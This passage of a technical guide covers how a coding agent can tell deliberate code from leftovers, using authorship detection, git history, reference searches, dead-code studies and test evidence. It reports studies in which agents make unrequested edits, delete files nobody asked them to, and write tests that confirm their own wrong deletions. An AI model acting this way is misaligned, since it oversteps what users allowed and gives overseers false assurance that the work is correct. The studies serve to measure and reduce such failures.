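| Ghaleb, fingerprinting | Name the agent behind a pull request | 100% | 0.97 |
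| Ghaleb, AgenTag | Agent or person, per pull request | 50% | 0.89 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, balanced sample | Agent or person, per commit | 50% | Up to 0.78 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, full test set | Agent or person, per commit | 5.9% | 0.40 |

The last score follows from the precision and recall above and covers only agents' commits. The difference between 0.89 and 0.40 is largely due to the mix of agents' and people's work. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 89% of agents' work and 89% of people's. On a balanced set, 89% of its flags are right, but if agents account for 5.9% of the work, only 34% are right, which is almost exactly the precision Horikawa and colleagues measured.

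Using descriptions alone, AgenTag scored 0.85, and 0.81 in a stricter test on unfamiliar repositories. Code was again the weakest source of evidence. An agent could infer very little about authorship from one odd constant, since a line such as `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37` looks the same whoever wrote it.

### Where an agent's choices come from

Even certain knowledge that an agent wrote a line leaves open why it did so. For that, a reader needs a record of the session. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, had such a record for a 21,000-line Python tool that recovers data formats from Apple's compiled software. Claude wrote all the code, tests and commits over 25 sessions, in response to 678 user instructions. Leith traced the code like this:

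1. A program split each function into blocks, starting a new one wherever the code branches.
2. It ran `git log -L` on each block to find its first commit. If the block had come from another file, the program searched for its text there, and then for the name of the function around it.
3. Leith located the command that had made each commit in the session transcript, which showed the instructions, replies and actions leading up to it.
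4. Two language models used this context to classify what had prompted each commit.

Searching by function name cut the share of blocks with no known origin from 11.4% to 0.4%, although another passage in the paper gives the remaining share as 1.9%. Of 1,848 blocks, 89% to 90% came from commits that Leith calls proactive, such as those based on design decisions, investigations of Apple's files or reviews of working code. The others came from commits made in response to a bug, a failed test or a similar discovery.

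Code can count as "proactive" even if the user didn't ask for each line. One instruction was to "look into improving the test coverage", which leaves many choices to Claude. Each block also takes the category of its whole commit, so a stray line in a planned commit would count as proactive. The result suggests that most of this codebase had some purpose, but it doesn't show how many of the details a person chose. It also comes from one project with one user.

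The transcripts contain events that git never recorded. In 15 of 105 coding episodes, the tests exposed a mistake that Claude corrected before committing. In other episodes, Claude deliberately broke the code to confirm that a test would fail, then restored it. If a session had stopped before Claude restored the code, the working tree would have contained a line that Claude wrote on purpose but nobody wanted in the program, much like item B.

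A developer can also ask the agent for its reasons. Leith checked statements Claude made during the project's own sessions and found that 91.1% of its explanations of existing mechanisms and 89.3% of its diagnoses of causes were accurate. But an agent that starts afresh without the transcript would have to infer the reason from the code.

### How people later change agents' code

If agents left many unwanted lines, other developers might change or delete them sooner. Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. They used `git blame --reverse` to follow each line from its merge until someone modified it or the end of 2025.

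When each pull request counted equally, developers had modified 28.0% of the lines attributed to agents and 34.5% of those attributed to people. Within the same repository, the modification rate was 17% lower for agents' lines. The difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally, which gives a few huge pull requests most of the weight.

The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified people's. (Rahman and colleagues classified commits by keyword, and found that a search for `auth` anywhere in a message also matches `Co-authored-by`. An agent searching the history for changes to authentication could make the same mistake.)

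An agent's name is therefore weak evidence that a line is a leftover. But a line can survive because nobody noticed it, so survival doesn't show that anyone chose it. The study also included only 31 pull requests from Claude Code, and all the code dates from before August 2025.

The lower rate came from Copilot and Codex. Code from Devin, which its maker presents as a more autonomous engineer, changed about as often as people's code over the whole period. Rahman and colleagues suggest that developers may take more responsibility for code when they start the task and review the result themselves. They didn't measure this, and Devin's pull requests were also older on average.

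### Whether merging an agent's choice makes it deliberate

Agents sometimes add things that nobody requested. *Wink* (2026) treats this as a category of misbehaviour that includes edits to unrelated files. In an example from *Adversarial Review* (2026), a system of several agents that discuss changes had to add one option to a table writer in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. During planning, one agent wondered what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. Another agent wrote a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting, `start_line=3`, and the patch failed its tests.

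That patch was part of an experiment. If a maintainer had merged it, the new method could arguably be called deliberate. The maintainer would have chosen to accept the patch and become responsible for it, as with a colleague's patch, and nobody expects a maintainer to have picked every number in a colleague's work. The method also had a purpose, unlike a forgotten debug edit, and other code might by now depend on it.

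The argument against is that a maintainer can accept a patch without choosing everything in it. A maintainer who wanted the new option could easily have overlooked a deleted setting elsewhere in the diff. Testora found 19 bugs in merged pull requests, so reviewers do miss effects they wouldn't have wanted. The agent's reason was also speculative, and the maintainer may never have seen it.

The argument against treating a merge as evidence of intent seems stronger for small details. In a project that merges everything through pull requests, every line on the main branch has been merged, deliberate or not, so the merge alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. An agent should look for a sign that a person noticed the specific choice, such as a request for it, a review comment or a later edit to the same line. If there is none, the choice was the earlier agent's, and whether to keep it depends on whether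 that agent's reason holds up.

Authorship also doesn't determine whether an agent may change code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether an agent has overstepped. Under them, having written a piece of code doesn't entitle an agent to change it when a developer only asks a question about it. So an agent that recognises its own earlier work in `upload.py` still needs a request that covers the change.

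### Item A with an agent trailer

Item A's commit, printed earlier, has no trailer and an author date in March 2024. In AIDev, the earliest pull request from any of the five agents Horikawa and colleagues studied dates from December 2024. So an agent probably didn't write this commit, although a code-completion tool could have suggested the line.

A newer commit would be harder to read. Suppose that Larkin's name was on the same change in March 2026, and that the message ended with a trailer:

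```
Raise upload timeout, gateway drops at 40 s

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The trailer suggests that Claude had some part in the commit, but it doesn't show who wrote the message or whether Claude changed the timeout, the library version or both. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents often write their own messages, and that commits range from fully autonomous work to work a developer has supervised or edited. The first line has only eight words, which is short for Claude Code, so Larkin may have written or trimmed it.

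The 40-second limit doesn't appear anywhere in the diff. Larkin may have mentioned it, or Claude may have read it in a log or made it up, so the message is somewhat weaker evidence than if Larkin had certainly written it. The gateway's configuration can confirm the limit, but not who wanted the change.

If Larkin asked for 37, the number is deliberate. If Larkin asked for something safely below 40 and Claude picked 37, only the margin is deliberate. Claude might also have raised the timeout unasked while updating the library, and Larkin might have committed both changes without noticing. The agent should leave 37 in place in all of these cases, because tidying the module gives it no reason to change a working timeout. If the exact value matters, the agent's user can ask Larkin whether the timeout was part of the original request.

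## Checking what other code refers to it

Git has no record of item C, but other files may still mention `upload_old.py`. Anything that imports, runs or copies the file would break without it. An agent should look for these references before it deletes or renames anything.

The agent can learn less from references about items A and B. If a function passes `VERIFY_TLS` to the HTTP library, the program uses the setting, but that doesn't mean anyone wants its value to be `False`.

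### Where to search, and in what order

Text search comes first because it is fast and covers every kind of file. `git grep -n upload_old` lists each line in a tracked file that contains the name. The search term leaves off `.py` because Python imports do. The command skips untracked and ignored files by default, but adding `--untracked --no-exclude-standard` includes them. ripgrep, another common search tool, skips ignored files and hidden directories by default, so it misses `.github/workflows`, where many GitHub projects keep their automation.

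A text search for a common name such as `timeout` also returns comments and unrelated variables. A language server, a program that parses code and gives editors information about it, can list the references to a particular definition. If a file contains `from upload import UPLOAD_TIMEOUT as LIMIT`, the language server can also find each use of `LIMIT`, while a text search for `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` finds only the import. But a language server supports only certain programming languages and usually ignores configuration files.

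The third step is to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which. A tool starts from the program's entry points, follows the calls, and marks every function it reaches as live. The rest is dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result is never used. This method catches functions called only by other dead functions, which a plain reference search would count as in use.

Even a function with live callers may never run. Romano, Vendome and colleagues give an example from the drawing program LaTeXDraw in *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*. Its code for dots includes two rescaling methods, and its code for groups calls those methods on every figure in the group. But LaTeXDraw never puts a dot in a group, so the dot's methods never run. They are also faulty, and would move the dot instead of resizing it. A call-graph tool would mark them as live unless it took into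 account which figures a group can hold.

The remaining places are mostly outside the program's own code:

| Where to look | What a reference can look like | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `handler: upload_old.main` | Search every file type for the name |
| Build scripts | `COPY upload_*.py /app/` | Look for wildcards that match the name |
| String-based loading | `import_module("upload_" + mode)` | Search for `import_module`, `__import__` and `getattr` |
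| Scheduled jobs | A line printed by `crontab -l` | Check the scheduler on each machine that runs the program |
| Users outside the repository | Another team's script that imports the module | Search their repositories, or ask them |

The search in the last row has no clear stopping point, because an agent can rarely see every repository that uses a published library or know who runs a script by hand.

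### Why static analysis misses references

Language servers and many call-graph tools usually rely on static analysis, which examines code without running it. The expression `import_module("upload_" + mode)` loads `upload_old` when `mode` is `"old"`, but the full name appears nowhere in the code. To find this reference, a tool would have to work out every value that `mode` can take. If the value comes from a database or user input, the code doesn't contain it.

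To be safe, a tool could treat every file whose name starts with `upload_` as in use, but if it did the same for every dynamic reference, it would find very little dead code. In practice, tools recognise some common patterns and miss the others.

Romano (2018), in *Exploring the use of rapid type analysis for detecting the dead method*, tested one such tool, Dead Code Finder, on four Java desktop applications. Caivano, Cassieri and colleagues (2023), in *On the spread and evolution of dead methods in Java desktop applications*, explain that the tool can infer some implicit calls, such as those that start a thread. They report that it averaged 84% precision and 87% recall. So about one in six of the methods it reported as dead were not dead, which is too many for an agent to delete code on this evidence alone. Four applications are a small sample, and the error rate could well be higher in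 a Python program that loads much of its code by name.

The alternative is to record which code runs. This catches dynamic references because it doesn't matter how the program reached the code. Caivano and colleagues describe two commercial web systems that researchers monitored this way. In one, developers removed 2,740 unused files, about 30% of a subsystem's files. In the other, 25% of the methods did not run during the observation period.

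Monitoring covers only the period and inputs observed, so three months of records could miss code that runs only for a yearly report. Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals, who recognised the same limit in debuggers. If a debugger shows code running, the code is alive, but code that doesn't run in one session may run in another.

### Why a reference shows dependence and not intention

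Callers can come to rely on behaviour that nobody intended. According to Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promised.

Suppose `VERIFY_TLS = False` stays on disk for a month, and a colleague uses that copy of the program to test uploads to a server with an expired certificate. The uploads work only because verification is off. Restoring `True` would break them, although nobody decided that the program should accept expired certificates. A reference search wouldn't reveal this dependence, because nothing in the colleague's setup mentions `VERIFY_TLS`.

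The order of events can help separate dependence from design. If one commit added both a function and its first caller, the author probably planned them together. If somebody else added the caller two years later, that person may simply have found the function and used it. The agent can run `git blame` on the calling line to see which is more likely. (A reference that comes only from a test is a special case, because the test may be the only thing keeping the code in use.)

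### Code that nothing refers to

Unused code is common. Romano and colleagues analysed 35 open-source Java applications with graphical interfaces and found dead methods in 32 of them. The mean share of dead methods per application was 16%, and the median was 12%. They left out libraries because a library's callers are mostly in other projects, so their tool would have reported methods as dead that those projects use. An agent tidying a library can make the same mistake.

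Code that nothing refers to may still be deliberate, because developers sometimes write code before anything needs it. One of the interviewed professionals was adapting a program to a manufacturer's 2014 and 2015 televisions and also wrote code for the 2016 models, knowing it would be dead until they arrived. Another kept unused getters and setters, short methods that read or change a value, in case they became useful.

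Caivano and colleagues followed dead methods through 1,587 commits in 23 Java applications. On average, 90% of an application's dead methods had been dead since someone wrote them, rather than losing their callers in a later change. Developers eventually removed an average of 39% of dead methods and put 20% to use, and the other 41% were still dead at the end. The share put to use varied widely, from none in several applications to more than half in four others.

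In a study of five applications, methods that developers later removed had been dead for significantly more commits than methods they later used. An unused method from last week may therefore be unfinished work, but one that has been unused for a hundred commits probably isn't. However, the study didn't record developers' reasons, and some of the methods it counted as dead were probably in use, because it relied on Dead Code Finder.

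Keeping every unused method just in case also has a downside. Caivano and colleagues summarise experiments, mostly with students, in which dead code made unfamiliar programs harder to understand and change. Some participants wasted time editing dead code unrelated to their task.

### What a 94% score on labelled snippets leaves out

*DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports using a language model to detect unused code with an F1 score of 94% and unreachable code with an F1 score of 97%. GPT-4o scored 41% and 64% on the same test.

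Their system works in three steps:

1. A small language model classifies a whole program as normal, as containing unused code, or as containing unreachable code.
2. To locate the dead lines, the system removes one line at a time and repeats the classification. If the probability of dead code falls, it marks the removed line as suspect. (It masks conditions such as `if a < 0` instead of deleting them, because deleting one would change the program's logic.)
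3. A larger model, which Chen and colleagues trained for this task, checks the suspect lines, explains the problem and proposes a corrected program.

The test programs came from websites that set programming problems and mark the answers automatically. Chen and colleagues took the labels for unused code from two static analysis tools and assumed the tools were always right. The 94% therefore measures agreement with those tools. If a program loaded a function through a string and the tools missed it, the system would be marked correct for missing it too.

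To test detection of unreachable code, the researchers inserted blocks behind conditions that can never be true. The system outperformed IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor, which recognised only 18 of their 62 patterns. Because the researchers planted this code themselves, the result may not hold for unreachable code in real projects.

The test programs also stand alone, and the small model can read only 512 tokens at a time. There are no other modules, configuration files, scheduled jobs or outside users, so the system never has to decide whether something elsewhere needs the code.

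An "unused" label also doesn't show what the programmer meant. In an example from the paper, a variable called `s3` is unused because the programmer typed `'s3'`, with quotation marks, where the variable should have been. The label is correct, but the right fix is to remove the quotation marks, not to delete the variable.

### Cleaning up a repository without its history

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, tested coding agents on whole repositories. They built 200 tasks from 34 popular Python projects:

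1. They compared older versions of each project with a recent one and collected code that developers had since deleted.
2. They put some of that code back into the recent version, without changing the code already there.
3. They ran the project's tests and kept the task only if at least one test file that used to pass now failed.
4. They replaced the git history with a single commit, set every file's time to 1 January 2000, and hid the tests they would use for scoring.

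The agent was told that remnants of an older version were back in the code, and was asked to remove them without disturbing anything else. It had no history or file times, so it had to rely on references, the code itself, and any tests it could see or wrote itself. It had an hour and no internet access. On average, the inserted code was 257 lines spread over 16 files.

Yuan and colleagues use an example from Jedi, a library that suggests code completions, to illustrate how they extracted old code. A helper function had converted data for Python 2, and a two-line branch in another function called it. The developers deleted both when Jedi dropped support for Python 2. If both came back, a reference search would find a caller for the helper, so the helper might appear to be in use. An agent would have to notice that the caller was obsolete too.

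An agent resolved a task if every scoring test passed afterwards:

| Model | Tasks resolved | Inserted lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% |

Most agents found much of the old code but failed the task, since one missed remnant or one wrong deletion can make a test fail. In 12.4% of the unresolved runs, the agent had deleted at least 90% of the inserted lines. Some models ran out of time, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which hit the one-hour limit in 62% of its unresolved runs. GPT-6 Astra, however, submitted its work as finished in all 154 of its unresolved runs.

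All seven models broke working tests in some runs. This could not happen in 87 tasks, because the inserted code had already made every scoring test file fail. The other 113 tasks gave 791 runs across the seven models, and in 115 of those runs (about 15%) the agent broke at least one test file that had passed before. In 72 of the 115, it also repaired a test file that had been failing, so an agent that sees one test recover can't assume that its deletions were safe.

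Finding the right file was evidently only part of the difficulty. For a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues then gave three models a list of the files that contained old code. GPT-6.1 Sol's resolution rate rose from 15.0% to 27.5%, while Qwen3.8-27B resolved one more task than before and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash one fewer.

### When nobody asks for a cleanup

On the same 40 tasks, the researchers also replaced the cleanup instructions with a general request to find out why the repository wasn't working and fix it. The agents deleted far less of the old code:

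| Model | Lines deleted when asked to clean up | Lines deleted when asked to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

Resolution rates changed less consistently. GPT-6.1 Sol still resolved 15.0% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 20.0% to 10.0% and Qwen3.8-27B from 10.0% to 5.0%.

Agents' general reluctance to delete code may explain some of the drop in deletions, but the new request also didn't mention that old code had returned, and it included an instruction to avoid unrelated edits. An agent that fixed a failure and left an unused function alone was arguably doing what the user wanted. In the running example, a request to repair a failed upload would give an agent little reason to remove `upload_old.py`.

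### Two wrong judgements about what to keep

In one Jedi task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found an obsolete method that saved an object's state. The correct solution was to delete it, but the agent kept it and added a matching method to restore the state. The agent apparently took the lack of a restore method as a sign of unfinished work.

Kimi K3 made the opposite mistake in explainshell, a program that explains shell commands. It deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the hidden tests, which had passed before the edit, failed because it called the missing method. The agent's test didn't check whether anything depended on the method. Searching for callers or testing the features around the method would have been a better check.

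RepoClean does not measure how much history would have helped, because none of the agents had any. Restoring the original history would reveal the answer, as leftover commits did in SWE-Bench-Pro. The tasks also differ from ordinary tidying because every one contains old code that breaks something, while most leftovers, including item C, cause no failure. The results show how hard it is to separate old code from current code by reading it, but they don't give an error rate for a working repository.

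### Acting without reading the dependencies

Some agents don't look for references at all. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested ten combinations of agent program and model on tasks from 115 repositories. For each task they listed the files that the agent needed to inspect, and a language model compared the list with the agent's log. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 96.5% of a sample. The range in each row runs from the best combination to the worst:

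| Kind of task | Runs with a reading failure |
|---|---|
| Writing a function | 21.7–33.3% |
| Adding, moving or deleting files | 18.5–67.5% |
| Running or testing a function | 51.0–98.5% |

These figures overstate how often agents acted without checking first, because a run also counted as a failure if the agent read files that were not on the list. The models are all from 2025, and current ones may do better.

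One of the file tasks is close to item C. Do and colleagues moved a file from one project into a package in another and asked the agent to remove the file that didn't belong. The misplaced file's imports no longer worked, so checking the imports would have identified it. In some runs, they found that agents skipped this check and deleted the wrong file. Across all the file tasks, agents deleted files without being asked in 3.5% to 24.0% of runs.

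With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, written rules telling agents to read more reduced reading failures from 52.2% to 39.3% in the agent program smolagents, but only from 59.9% to 56.1% in another, OpenHands. Do and colleagues then built CODE-KIT, which selects rules and special tools for each task, including tools that trace references and analyse dependencies. CODE-KIT reduced the failure rate to 20.7% in smolagents and 43.5% in OpenHands. Failures remained where a dependency went beyond the direct imports that the tools report.

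### Item C and the scheduled job

For item C, a search of the Python files finds nothing, but a search of all tracked files finds one line:

```
$ git grep -n upload_old -- '*.py'
$ git grep -n upload_old
jobs.yaml:14:    command: python upload_old.py
```

No Python code imports `upload_old.py`, so a language server would report no references to it and a call graph would leave it out. But a scheduled job in `jobs.yaml` runs it as a separate program.

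The job may not be working. Git tracks `jobs.yaml` but not `upload_old.py`, so a fresh clone contains the job without the script it needs. Unless the scheduler uses this directory, or a copy to which someone added the script by hand, the job fails every time it starts. The agent can check whether a scheduler reads `jobs.yaml` and look for a log of the last run.

The line also connects item C to the history, which it lacked before. `git blame -L 14,14 jobs.yaml` shows the commit that last changed the line, and its author may know what the script is for. The commit might show that someone wrote the script for this job and forgot to run `git add`, or that someone pointed the job at a spare copy of `upload.py` to keep it running during a rewrite. In the second case, the job depends on a file that nobody meant to keep.

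Either way, the agent should leave `upload_old.py` where it is and tell the developer that a scheduled job refers to an untracked file. If it had searched only for imports and then deleted the file, the mistake might have gone unnoticed until the job failed that night.

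## Checking whether tests cover it or assert it

A test that required item A's timeout to stay below the gateway's 40-second limit would be good evidence that someone chose the value with care. Most tests are weaker evidence. In the example, 14 tests run the line `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37`, and all 14 still pass when the agent changes 37 to 36.

| What the agent finds | What it shows | A test of item A that would do this |
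|---|---|---|
| A test runs the line | The tests reach the code | Any test that imports `upload.py` |
| A test fails when the line changes | The test depends on the current behaviour | One that contains `assert UPLOAD_TIMEOUT == 37` |
| A test states a requirement | Someone wanted the behaviour, unless the test merely describes what the code did | `test_timeout_below_gateway_limit`, which contains `assert UPLOAD_TIMEOUT < 40` |

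Coverage, the share of code that runs when the tests run, measures only the first of these. Python runs item A's line when anything imports the file, so the 14 tests would cover it even if none of them uploaded anything.

The test in the last row would pass at 36, because 36 is below 40. Since a small change can miss a real requirement, the agent should also try values that conflict with the known reason for the line. For item A these are 30, which the commit message implies was too short, and 41, which exceeds the gateway's limit. All 14 tests pass with those values too, so no test protects the timeout.

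### Changing the line safely

The agent shouldn't run this experiment on the developer's own copy of `upload.py`. Saving the file would replace its mtime, and undoing the change carelessly could discard item B. A separate working tree avoids both problems:

1. Run `git worktree add --detach ../check HEAD`, which writes the last commit's files to a new directory.
2. Find the tests that run the line. With pytest, a common test runner for Python, the pytest-cov plug-in can record this if the agent adds `--cov-context=test`. Pytest normally imports the code before the first test starts, so a constant's own line may have no test listed beside it. The agent can look up the line that uses the constant instead.
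3. Run those tests before changing anything. A test that already fails, or fails at random, gives no information about the change.
4. Break the line on purpose, for instance by deleting the number. If the tests still pass, they are importing another copy of the module, and later passes would mean nothing.
5. Change the value and run the tests again.
6. If a test fails, read what it checks, then use `git blame` to find the commit that added the check.

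The new directory has `VERIFY_TLS = True` because item B was never committed. The agent can change it to `False` there and run the tests again. If a test then fails because the program accepted a bad certificate, that is strong evidence that item B doesn't belong in the program.

The commit that added a failing test may show why someone wrote the test. Danglot, Monperrus and colleagues (2019), in *An Approach and Benchmark to Detect Behavioral Changes of Commits*, say that a commit should include a test that specifies its change by failing on the code before the commit and passing on the code after it. Item A's commit changed only `upload.py` and `requirements.txt`, so it has no such test.

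*TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) gives an example of a commit whose test asserts the new behavior. A developer of jCasbin, a Java library for access control, changed a function to find `eval(...)` anywhere in an expression, where previously the whole expression had to match. The new test used an expression with `eval(...)` at the end, so anyone reading it later could tell that the looser matching was deliberate.

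But developers often make deliberate changes without a test. In an example from Danglot and colleagues, an XWiki developer made a comparison method take an object's version into account, but didn't add or change any tests. Someone could undo that change and every test would still pass.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing applies the same experiment to a whole body of code. A tool makes one small change at a time, such as replacing `+` with `-`, `<` with `<=`, or one constant with another, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. Changing 37 to 36 by hand also makes a mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

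Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, made 60,780 mutants of code in and around the functions changed by 145 pull requests from three established Python projects. The existing tests killed 58.6% of the usable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit, a quantum-computing framework, and 16.0% in the input and output module of pandas, a data-analysis library. These projects' tests would probably kill a larger share of mutants in other code, because the researchers picked pull requests whose changes the tests didn't fully run.

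Some surviving mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test could kill them. No general method can identify all of these equivalent mutants. Charoosaei and colleagues gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that would kill each survivor. It succeeded for about 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The others were either equivalent or too hard for the model.

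These figures limit how much an agent can conclude when a change survives the tests. Most of the code in those functions was presumably deliberate, yet between 41% (SciPy) and 84% (pandas) of the mutants survived. If changes to incidental code always survived, the likelihood ratio of a survival would be 0.41 in SciPy and 0.84 in pandas, which would lower a 50% probability that a line is deliberate to 29% and 46%. If the tests caught some of those changes, the probability would fall less.

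For item A, the ratio must be very close to 1. A test could distinguish 36 from 37 only by comparing the constant with a fixed number or by simulating an upload that takes between 36 and 37 seconds. Few developers would write either test, even if they had chosen the value carefully.

### Tests that record whatever the code did

A test that fails when the line changes can still be poor evidence of intent. Developers sometimes write characterization tests, which record what existing code does so they can reorganise it without changing its behaviour. If the code has a bug, the test records the bug. Somebody wanted the behaviour to stay the same during that work, but that doesn't mean anyone had judged it to be right.

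Snapshot tests do this automatically. The first run saves the program's output to a file, and later runs compare new output with that file. If a snapshot of the upload settings contained `"timeout": 37`, changing the value would make the test fail. But the first run would have saved any other value, such as 30 or 370, in the same way, and a developer can usually regenerate every snapshot in a project with one command.

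Danglot and colleagues' tool writes such checks automatically. It removes the assertions from an existing test, runs what remains, reads values from the resulting objects, and adds an assertion for each value. This suits their purpose of detecting when a commit changes behaviour, but an agent that later found one of those assertions might easily mistake it for a requirement.

Language models often write tests in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Software Testing*, a 2025 research roadmap, looked at 20 methods that use language models to generate assertions. Of these, 75% gave the model the program under test, 30% gave it a specification and 20% documentation. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that a regression test generator may read the code and keep the tests that pass on it. If 37 were a typo, such a generator would still write a test that expects 37.

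To measure what happens when the code is wrong, Charoosaei and colleagues took mutants that the projects' own tests had missed, treated them as faulty pull requests, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write tests for the changed lines. The model saw the old code and the faulty new code but not the correct version. It could revise each test for up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered the target lines.

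| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row enforce the fault, because repairing the code would make them fail. In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test passed only if the call raised that error.

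Test generators normally discard tests that fail on the code being tested, which here would leave only the first and third rows. Between 11% and 29% of the tests in those rows enforced the fault. A stronger model than Haiku might have done better, but any generator that keeps only passing tests will discard the ones that reveal a fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues also carried each fault and its test forward through the project's later pull requests, and 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. An agent arriving months later could find an odd line, a test that requires it, and a history in which both survived dozens of changes.

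### When the same agent wrote the code and the test

A test in the same commit as the line shows that whoever wrote the test was aware of the behaviour, so the line is less likely to be a stray debug edit. But the test isn't independent evidence that the behaviour is correct. If an agent misread the request and then wrote both the code and the test, the two will probably contain the same mistake.

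Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested this on short programming tasks with five models. They collected faulty solutions that the models had written, favouring faults that were hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation where it had supposedly written the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the continued conversation detected about 14%. Line coverage doesn't explain the difference, because the tests executed more than 95% of the code's lines on average with every model in both conditions. In a related experiment, adding the task description barely helped once the model could see the code. Asking the model to reason first didn't remove the disadvantage either.

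Other results are more favourable to agents' tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository, and for changes of similar size, pull requests involving an agent added tests more often than others, and the added tests were more likely to check the result. The study found no difference in how well the two groups' tests covered their production changes. It did not examine whether the checks described what the developers had wanted.

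The best agent in Wang and colleagues' benchmark succeeded on 77.5% of code changes, meaning it wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. This standard is stricter than coverage, but it treats the new code as correct, so a test that enforced a mistake in the change would also meet it.

An agent can also write a test that confirms its own wrong decision. In RepoClean, Kimi K3 removed a method it should have kept and wrote a test to check that the method was gone. Before treating a test as independent evidence, it is worth checking whether the expected value appears outside the code, such as in the request, an issue or the gateway's configuration.

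### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test's name can also describe behaviour that the test no longer checks. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library for reading HTML. A commit changed where the library puts line breaks, but one test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text. The developer later rewrote the test to compare the formatted output.

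Shang and colleagues call such tests stale, and found that coding agents were bad at identifying them, with an average F1 score of about 36% across seven combinations of agent and model. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, which can't uncover a stale test. Deliberately changing the line can uncover one, because the test will still pass when it should fail.

### What a missing test means

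A missing test is weak evidence about whether code was intentional if the project has few tests. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code in agents' merged pull requests was run by existing tests. The tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of 1,664 Python pull requests, but ran 71.1% of the changed lines in the median Java pull request.

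Suppose that in a poorly tested module no test checks 90% of the deliberate lines or 95% of the incidental ones. The likelihood ratio of a missing test is then 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and an even chance that a line is deliberate falls only to 49%. In a well-tested module the shares might be 10% and 60%. The ratio would then be about 0.17, and the chance would fall to 14%. (All four percentages are invented.)

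A missing test should be judged against the tests for similar code nearby. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests missed over 80% of the lines agents had added inside error-handling blocks, in both languages. A timeout mostly matters when something goes wrong, so it may lack a test even in a module with plenty of tests for normal uploads. If changing the neighbouring constants made tests fail and changing `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` didn't, the missing test would be somewhat more informative, but the commit message would still outweigh it.

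### Tests rarely check that code is gone

Most tests check what a program does. If a developer removes an obsolete branch while making a repair, and an agent making the same repair leaves it in, both versions may pass. In that case, passing tests don't show that anyone wanted the branch.

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, studied how often models keep code that the intended change would remove, which they call deletion avoidance. They began with patches from five models on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from Python projects and scores patches by running tests. On 197 tasks that all five models solved, the patches left an average of between 28.3% and 34.8% of the developer's deletions undone per task.

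The models edited the correct file for over 92% of the deleted lines, but removed the exact line in at most 51.6% of cases. Instead, they often kept the old code and added a condition or a fallback around it, a pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues call Guard-and-Go. In one case, the developer deleted an obsolete assignment and the model moved it under an `else`. A language model that classified the patches found this pattern in 494 of the 1,703 that passed, or 29.0%.

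In the most common form of Guard-and-Go, the new condition handles the reported problem and the old code still runs for every other input. Deleting the old code later might well break a test, because ordinary inputs now pass through it. That failure would show that the program now depends on the old code, even though the original developer found a way to do without it.

To measure what the tests missed, Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote extra checks for 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. Each check read the source file and failed if a chosen piece of code was still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each task once. Of the 136 attempts, 86 passed the original tests, but 29 of those 86 (33.7%) still contained the code that the developer had removed.

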